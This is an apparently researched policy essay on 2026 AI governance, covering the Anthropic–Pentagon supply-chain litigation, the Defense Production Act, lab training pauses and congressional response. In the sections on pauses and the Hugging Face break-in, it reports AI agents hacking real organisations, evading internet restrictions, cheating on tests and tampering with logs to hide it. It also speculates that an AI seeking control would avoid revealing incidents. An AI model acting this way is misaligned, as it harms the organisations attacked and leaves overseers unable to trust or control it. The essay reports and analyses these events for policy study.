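The argument about who should decide is also stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on autonomous weapons. The weapons limit was largely a technical warning that the product was too unreliable for the task, much like the maximum speed an aircraft maker sets. The surveillance limit rested more on a judgement that the law was out of date, which is normally for legislators to make. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the executive often decides for itself what is lawful until a court disagrees, and that a secret surveillance programme may run for years before any court reviews it.

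### Two rulings on the same dispute

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The San Francisco court suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memo as a reason the risk had grown. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. The court was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while they were in force. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became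 public.

The designation also failed under the first law, Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery. Officials had not given Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand, and the record did not show what milder measures they had considered.

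Challenges to the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict.

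On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning any harm. He reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would not do what it needed.

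The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. In its view, the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the majority also saw national security as a reason to resolve ambiguities in the government's favour.

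The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public campaigning for AI safety, which suggested that the campaigning had not prompted the Pentagon's action.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,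 similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

| | San Francisco court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
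| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Pentagon may exclude Claude |

### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws to different government actions. The D.C. majority accepted that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. The San Francisco court's permanent injunction still applies to the other designation and the related measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

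The government's lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the San Francisco court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The courts' accounts of motive are harder to reconcile. From largely the same events, one court saw punishment for speech and the other saw a failed negotiation. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have had different motives for different measures. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so it would be surprising if his reasons differed much.

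Anthropic's loss in Washington mattered more to its customers than its win in San Francisco. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that one government win was enough to put contractors who rely on Claude at risk.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its decision, preferably with all its active judges taking part. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would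 probably agree to rehear the case, and noted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### What the dispute means for other safety policies

The dispute was about limits on how a customer may use a model, not the tests and thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But the D.C. majority's reasoning could extend to some protections in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons, and by the majority's reading, that training also manipulates what the model does. An official would still have to determine that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Few officials would want to make that case over a safeguard against biological weapons, but a safeguard that slowed down military hackers would be more open to challenge.

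Companies may now give up restrictions before anyone threatens them. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. These groups supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm, but the fear is plausible. Other companies could see that refusing brought a penalty and that a rival who agreed could get the contract.

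Anthropic kept both restrictions through the ultimatum and the ban. National Law Review notes that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, a figure the D.C. majority cited when it doubted how much the designation had hurt the company. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement because most of its business was elsewhere. The San Francisco court also helped by blocking the wider bans within a month, before most customers had to choose between Anthropic and the government.

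### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, companies restrained themselves although no law required them to. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

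Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This came six months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, and it was much narrower than that pledge, which covered the development of a model as a whole.

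OpenAI went further in September, when it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference" with tools for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traces this decision to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, while Associated Press links it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

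The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Reuters. This is probably the year's most impressive example, because OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results. OpenAI can still release a corrected version.

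Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei's other proposals, for coordination within the industry and between governments, require other companies and governments to agree.

### What made restraint possible

Most of these pauses followed incidents that were embarrassing and hard to deny. An agent that breaks into other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens customers, so a company concerned only with profit might also have stopped to fix the problem. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution. A senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, and California sued over it in November. No statute required the pauses, but the legal risk probably made them easier to justify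 to investors.

Timing may also have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the industry's closest rivals, were both dealing with escaped agents in the same summer, so neither could easily present itself as the safe alternative. When OpenAI paused again in September, it had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, so it had a new model to sell while training stopped. The first pauses were also short, and even in a close race, losing two weeks of training is a small sacrifice to find out why a model attacks other people's computers.

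These facts don't show that the pauses were insincere, but they make them weak evidence of what a company would do if a model passed every public test, rivals were about to overtake the company, and the only reason to delay was a worrying internal result. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that case, and it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI withheld the model for many months while losing customers to competitors.

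### Whether it would last

Commercial pressure on both companies is likely to grow once they sell shares to the public. Shareholders who expected rapid growth may accept one product delay after a scandal, but be less patient with a second delay when there has been no scandal. Managers can use the clauses about rivals to justify ending a pause, and Anthropic's revised policy no longer requires a pause when a competitor is close behind.

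Pressure from the state could be harder to resist. During the pauses, the companies withheld nothing that the Pentagon had publicly demanded, so they did not face the kind of pressure that Hegseth's ultimatum put on Anthropic. A government that urgently wanted a model for cyber operations could offer a large contract to whichever company resumed first. If a company refused, officials could now cite an appeals court ruling that treats a supplier's built-in restrictions as a possible reason to exclude it.

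Outside evaluators could make a company's promises more credible, because a promise to admit them is easier to check than a promise to be careful. If a company sent evaluators away after an alarming result, the evaluators would know, and the company's employees might too. How much this helps depends on whether evaluators can publish without the company's permission and whether the company can end their access at will. The White House Accord includes a promise of outside auditors but no penalty for ignoring them.

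A contract could give an evaluator stronger rights, such as a fixed term, a guaranteed right to publish and a payment if the company ended access early. That would work like the bond in the registry proposal and would not need a new law, but it would still need courts willing to enforce it and a government that did not punish the company for signing it.

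## Can powers created for safety be turned to other ends?

A hostile government can keep an AI safety measure and use it for another purpose, which may be worse than repealing it. Companies that report their training plans also tell officials who is building the largest models. Officials who test a model before its release get early use of it. An official with the power to block dangerous models might block one because the president dislikes the company that made it.

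Sometimes the same work serves both safety and other ends. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency selects the models for early government access. The agency also gathers foreign intelligence, so its tests could show it which models would be most useful for its own hacking. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, mentions this early access and warns that governments' own use of AI could weaken the checks on them.

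### The Defense Production Act

The main American example is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for "national defense". Three of its parts, called titles, are still in force.

Title I contains the strongest powers. The president can put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, which for an AI company might mean answering the government's requests first. Officials use this power routinely. The president can also make a company accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the allocation power since.

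Title III of the Defense Production Act authorises subsidies, loans and purchases to expand production. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. AI companies could use such an agreement to slow down together, but only if the president wanted them to.

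Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make safety reports compulsory. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concludes that the order relied mainly on section 705. The Commerce Department had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Biden's demand for continuing reports in peacetime was unusual. LawAI thought the public arguments that the order was illegal were weak, but saw a real question of executive overreach.

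Presidents have also stretched the Act in other ways. Grabow's Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the Act's money to increase fuel production and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York as the latest recipient. A subsidy is much milder than an order to a company, but these cases suggest that the words "national defense" do little to limit a president.

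Congress has renewed the Act only briefly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the Act's expiry from 30 September 2026 to 11 December. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September. Many other programmes also expire on 11 December. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed further temporary extensions and a larger year-end package among the likely outcomes.

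### What the Act could make Anthropic do

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He assumes that Hegseth meant Title I, which would be a huge escalation from Biden's requests for information. He thinks the legality of using Title I depends on what the government demanded.

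The milder demand would be for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set those terms. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, so the government is asking for something Anthropic doesn't sell to anyone. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk", but Rozenshtein himself thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

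A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which gives the government an argument, but courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. In 2016 a judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though that case involved a weaker law, so the government would have a better chance under the Act. Forced retraining might also violate freedom of speech if training a model counts as an editorial choice, which no court has settled.

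Anthropic could not safely have ignored an order while it waited for an answer, because the Act has criminal penalties. It would probably have obeyed under protest and asked a court for an emergency block, which can take only days. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Anthropic refused in the end, and Hegseth excluded it from defence work under other laws.

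Hegseth's threat against Anthropic is only partial evidence that safety measures give hostile governments new powers. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Defense Production Act does not cover AI. But Title I of the Act is more than seventy years old, and Hegseth could have made the same threat if Biden had never asked for a safety report. The case is better evidence that a government can threaten an AI company without relying on a safety law.

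### A model of how successors exploit procedures

A subtler danger is that a later government may use procedures meant to keep officials within the law to learn how to get around them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this, without data. The model covers governments' use of AI in their own administration, not laws regulating AI companies.

The model has three stages. A country starts with a fixed set of safeguards, such as independent reviewers and courts. A government under pressure to save money then decides how much official work to pass through AI systems and how far to standardise the checks on their output. Finally, a successor, who with some probability is an autocrat, inherits the whole arrangement.

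Peterson assumes the law clearly permits some actions, clearly forbids others, and leaves many open to dispute. The review process either passes or flags each proposed action. An autocrat can break the law openly and hope nobody intervenes, or propose a disputed action and keep rewording the proposal until it passes. Peterson calls the line between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface". Standardised checks make this line more predictable, so officials learn more from each rejection.

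In the simplest version, the chance that rewording works at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that a single attempt passes review and lasts long enough to do damage, and n is the number of attempts. If q is 1 per cent and officials can make 20 attempts in each of ten offices, their chance of success is 87 per cent. If they can make only two attempts per office, it falls to 18 per cent. If they can make all 200 attempts but courts reverse half the harmful actions in time, the chance is still 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Peterson pays so much attention to limiting attempts.

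More standardisation can therefore help at first and do harm later. The following figures, also invented, illustrate this.

| Standardisation of checks | Open abuse succeeds | Reworded abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Medium | 20% | 26% | 41% |
| High | 15% | 39% | 48% |

Improving records from low to medium quality makes open abuse much harder to get away with. Improving them further adds less of that benefit and mainly makes the checks easier to learn.

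Peterson also finds that a temporary push for efficiency can create lasting danger. Governments can expand AI faster than they can pass laws or hire independent staff, and later governments may find a full rebuild too expensive.

Oversight can still protect the public in this model. Better records for outside overseers always reduce the risk if they don't also make the checks more predictable for insiders. The risk is also lower when officials can submit only a limited number of versions, when reviewers are separate from the people who carry out policy, when courts can reverse abuses quickly, and when AI only advises officials.

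The weakest assumption is probably that many disputed cases remain after standardisation. Clearer rules can also settle these cases, leaving an autocrat fewer to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if the rules settle them fast enough, extra standardisation may never become harmful.

The argument applies to AI safety law only by analogy, but the Anthropic dispute suggests the analogy is reasonable. Officials who read the San Francisco ruling could correct their procedural mistakes next time and still have the same motive. The finding of retaliation would be harder to get around, since it rested partly on their own words.

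### Powers that governments already have

Refusing to create AI oversight may do little to keep a hostile government from controlling AI companies. Besides the Defense Production Act, LawAI lists export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law as promising ways for the American government to oversee advanced AI without a new statute. Although LawAI concludes that these could not support a complete licensing system, an official who only wants to put pressure on one company needs much less.

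LawAI considered very aggressive uses of Title I unlikely because recent administrations had been hesitant to use its full scope. Hegseth's threat shows that this hesitancy gives little protection, since a new administration does not have to share it.

The events of 2026 also support this side. Biden's reporting rules were gone and no federal safety law had replaced them, yet the administration could still block the expansion of Project Glasswing and restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

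Some AI governance researchers expect such control to grow gradually, which they call "soft nationalisation". They doubt that the government will take over AI companies outright, because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding, the largest companies have built their businesses around AI, and American politicians mostly believe in private competition. Officials can get what they want in smaller steps. They might start with reporting rules, place permanent staff inside companies as the nuclear regulator does at power stations, and later require approval for large training runs or important customers. In an extreme case they could appoint directors, as the government did at two mortgage companies in 2008.

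This is a prediction about what governments will do, not a recommendation. If it is right, governments will take control anyway, and safety advocates can mainly influence what form that control takes. But the early steps look like safety measures, so advocates who support them may be making the later steps easier.

New powers can still make matters worse. An official who has to stretch a law from 1950 may lose in court, but would probably win with a clear licensing statute. Suppose a new oversight power does 10 units of good under a well-meaning government and 15 units of harm under a hostile one. It is worth having only if the chance of a hostile government is below 40 per cent. If existing laws already let a hostile government do two-thirds of that harm, the new power adds only 5 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much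 a new law would add to the powers officials already have.

### Building capacity early

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Winter and Bullock of LawAI, argues that governments should avoid heavy AI regulation for now but prepare thoroughly to regulate later. They think AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what risks it will bring. Governments will eventually have to regulate AI because of its military importance, and they need years to hire experts and set up secure testing. A government that waits for certainty may regulate too harshly, or so badly that it harms industry without helping anyone.

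Winter and Bullock recommend reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model weights, and ways to share information with allies. These measures would cost companies little, and taxpayers would pay most of the cost. Winter and Bullock consider almost any such expense justified, arguing that a 5 per cent chance of helping would be worth a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money.

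That calculation works if the worst outcome is waste, but it is less convincing if a later government could use the same staff and information against companies or political opponents. Expertise seems fairly safe, because a government determined to control AI can do so clumsily without it, and knowledgeable staff may recognise an unjustified order and object. Legal powers are riskier. Winter and Bullock want these to be flexible, with definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. That would help a careful regulator keep up with AI, but it would also let a hostile one extend the rules to new targets. A law could reduce this problem by letting officials update technical thresholds but not the purposes for which they may use a power.

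### Designs that limit misuse

Forethought focuses on the government's own use of AI in the armed forces, intelligence and policing. It recalls that South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. An AI system trained only to obey might not refuse. Some current limits on such use are also easy to remove. For example, the Defense Department could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time.

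Forethought wants Congress to write such rules into law, perhaps through the annual defence and intelligence bills. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, and staff in secret programmes could report abuses to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security. Forethought admits some of these rules may slow the adoption of AI, which could weaken a democracy against foreign rivals.

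Logging would help with the National Security Agency's dual role. If a company submitted a model for safety testing and the agency used it to hack a foreign target, the log would show this. But foreign spies would want the log, because it would record secret operations.

Other designs also cost something in speed or secrecy.

| Design | Misuse it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Using a safety power for another purpose | Officials need a new law to deal with new dangers |
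| Reports to Congress and courts | Hiding abuse inside the executive | More people know secrets, and preparing reports takes time |
| Expiry date | Keeping a power after its purpose has gone | A useful power may lapse when officials need it |
| Publication | Treating companies unequally without explanation | Attackers may learn about weaknesses |
| Judicial review | Acting without legal grounds | Officials may have to wait for a judge |

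The Defense Production Act has a broad mandate and expires unless Congress renews it. Expiry has limited the Act somewhat, since four of its original seven titles have lapsed, including powers to requisition property and control prices. But in September 2026 Congress extended the rest in a bill that also funded the whole government, so few members could have voted against it over the threat to Anthropic. An expiry date is a stronger check if Congress has to vote on the power separately. Expiry dates can also help opponents of safety measures, who can end a good law just by blocking its renewal.

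In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew and revise the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Under the text on Bill Sponsor, a legislation website, the government could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for only one year. The president could extend that by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defence required it. This limit on rationing is sensible, but it might not stop an order forcing one company to supply the military. The bill would also widen part of the Act's definition of national defence.

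Reporting to several branches of government only helps if someone outside the executive wants to read the reports. The Democrats' victory in the midterms gives Congress more reason to do so, but when a president's own party controls both houses, it may ignore an embarrassing report. Insulating an agency from political control doesn't solve this problem, and may even protect an agency that loyalists have already taken over. Publication is useful because journalists, companies and voters can act when Congress won't. A testing agency could publish which models it restricted and why, while keeping its test questions and any software flaws secret.

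Judicial review did the most to protect Anthropic, but the protection was only partial because the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations. A law on AI safety could define more clearly what officials have to prove to a judge. Cato wants officials to persuade a judge before they shut down any model, which could take too long if the model is already attacking computers. Congress could instead let officials stop a dangerous model immediately, but make the order expire after a week unless a judge confirms it. Officials could still abuse this power for a week, which might lose a company a lot of money if it is in the middle of a product launch.

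## Does political support return soon enough to matter?

Safety laws and limits on the misuse of those laws both depend on a Congress and a president willing to adopt them. Support for such measures rises and falls. If AI advances as fast as some developers expect, support could return too late to matter.

### How attention turns into law

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why Congress can ignore a problem for years and then act suddenly. It describes three processes that run mostly separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or the public mood change what politicians will support. A *policy window* is a short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political support coincide, so the proposal can pass. It may close because politicians feel they have dealt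 with the problem, or because an attempt failed and nobody wants to spend more time on it.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible incident that can open such a window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland adds that these events are fairly rare, and that they do harm or point to greater harm to come, with the harm falling on a particular place or group. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster had more effect on policy when an organised group was ready to use it.

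One of his cases is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed a law 17 months after the spill. The law also required shipowners to phase in double-hulled tankers. Once shipowners had paid for the new ships, they had little reason to seek repeal.

Gun control in the United States shows how public attention can fade without producing a law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. Two senators, one from each party, wrote a proposal to require them, but it got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Senators knew that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to vote on that issue alone. Even after a shocking incident, a popular proposal with a majority in the legislature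 may therefore fail if a determined minority can block it.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a focusing event

In July 2026, OpenAI started about 10,000 AI agents in a test of their hacking skills. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and roughly 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

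The break-in fits only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and pointed to worse things to come. But it directly harmed one technology company, and few voters noticed any effect on their own lives. If the agents had shut down a hospital or an airport, many more people would have had a reason to complain to their representatives.

Congress began asking questions quickly. On 3 August the House cybersecurity panel asked Altman for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026). Soon afterwards 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. He held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend.

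Hawley wants AI developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, as makers of other faulty products do. Most of his party prefers voluntary commitments. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

### Bills that did not advance

Legislators also proposed several laws. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut down their systems. A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, listed by Crowell & Moring, covers liability for hacking by AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

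The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on the same day as the kill switch bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It grew out of their 4 June draft, which predated the break-in that drew attention to it. Kingdon would expect this, since a proposal that specialists have already worked out can move faster when a policy window opens.

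None of these bills had become law by early December. Eleven bills carrying most of Trahan and Obernolte's original package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to act on AI immediately. Speaker Mike Johnson instead cancelled the last day of votes, and the House recessed early until after the election.

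Johnson said he opposed a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that he thought companies that wanted to slow down could do so without the government. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". At Hawley's hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the argument about China, doubting that a state that restricts the internet so heavily would let AI agents run out of control. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January.

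Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) dismissed Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public opposition. Congress's record supports this view. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards over three years, but Congress did little, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside Congress, however, the break-in contributed to OpenAI's pauses in training and led California to sue the company.

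In a later scandal, in November, Nvidia's chief executive admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Within weeks, Lau and colleagues report, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Several export bills already existed, and Congress was about to pass the defence bill anyway. Supporters of AI safety laws also had bills ready in September, but Congress was not about to pass a larger bill to which they could be added. The argument about China also supported export limits but counted against slowing American developers.

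The break-in may still have helped to create the kind of organised group that Birkland considers important. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and assess what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. If it keeps its Republican members, it could have more influence on the response to the next incident than it had time to have on this one.

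### Preparing for an incident that may come too late

Some safety advocates conclude they should plan for further incidents. Political attention may last only a few weeks, so they want finished bills, expert witnesses and sponsors from both parties ready beforehand. Whittlestone gives similar advice. Advocates could also explain each incident in terms of national security, because the officials who most need persuading may care little about AI safety itself.

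The objection is that the first incident serious enough to change politics may also be irreversible. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and added that "next time, we may not be so lucky".

This worry is stronger for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks vary in scale, so there will probably be several costly ones before a catastrophic one. An AI system trying to take control would have a reason to avoid small incidents that might alert people. The agents in July tried to hide their cheating, though investigators found it. There might also be no useful warning before a biological catastrophe, since the first successful attack could start a pandemic.

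Waiting for incidents has other problems. A law written in a hurry may address the last accident and neglect a different danger. People may also get used to AI systems breaking into things and pay less attention to each new case. Advocates who exaggerate an incident to fit a favourite policy risk losing the trust they will need after a worse one. These are good reasons to prepare bills before the next incident and to seek whatever protection is possible in the meantime.

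### Agreement with regulation and votes for it

Large majorities already supported AI regulation before July. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) cites a June poll by the AI Policy Institute in which Americans concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by three to one. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents to a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". These polls asked different questions, so they can't show how much the break-in changed opinion.

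How much priority voters give the issue is harder to establish. The 56 per cent in the midterm exit poll included only 23 per cent who called the issue "crucial", and Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. They say the question was about data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about the broader subject of "AI and data centers". The Free Press Journal article also mentions a Wisconsin poll in which data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

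Asking people about a named issue tends to make it look more important than letting them choose an issue themselves. One commenter on Herd's post cites a poll that asked voters for their most important issue. About a third chose the economy and 7 per cent chose immigration, while AI was not among the leading answers.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for AI safety. In August, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their community, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). When the researchers asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Many opponents would presumably be satisfied if the company built the data centre in another state, which would not make its models safer.

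Politicians could therefore respond to public anger and still neglect the most serious risks. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's legislative framework from March. That framework covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill limited to those subjects might please many voters, but it would not require anyone to test whether a model could escape its developer's control.

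### What the election spending achieved

Two rival networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in 2026. Public First, which favours stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz help fund, spent at least $54 million. When NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates had won, as had 41 of Leading the Future's 48, and two more races were undecided.

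These counts are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also concentrated on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an Intercept analysis which found that, shortly before the election, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The Democratic victory in November therefore doesn't show that the safety network defeated the industry network.

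Leading the Future's best-known success, the defeat of Alex Bores in New York, cost it a further $25 million that OpenAI's president had planned to give. He dropped the plan after the company's employees pushed back. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who were behind California's and Colorado's AI laws.

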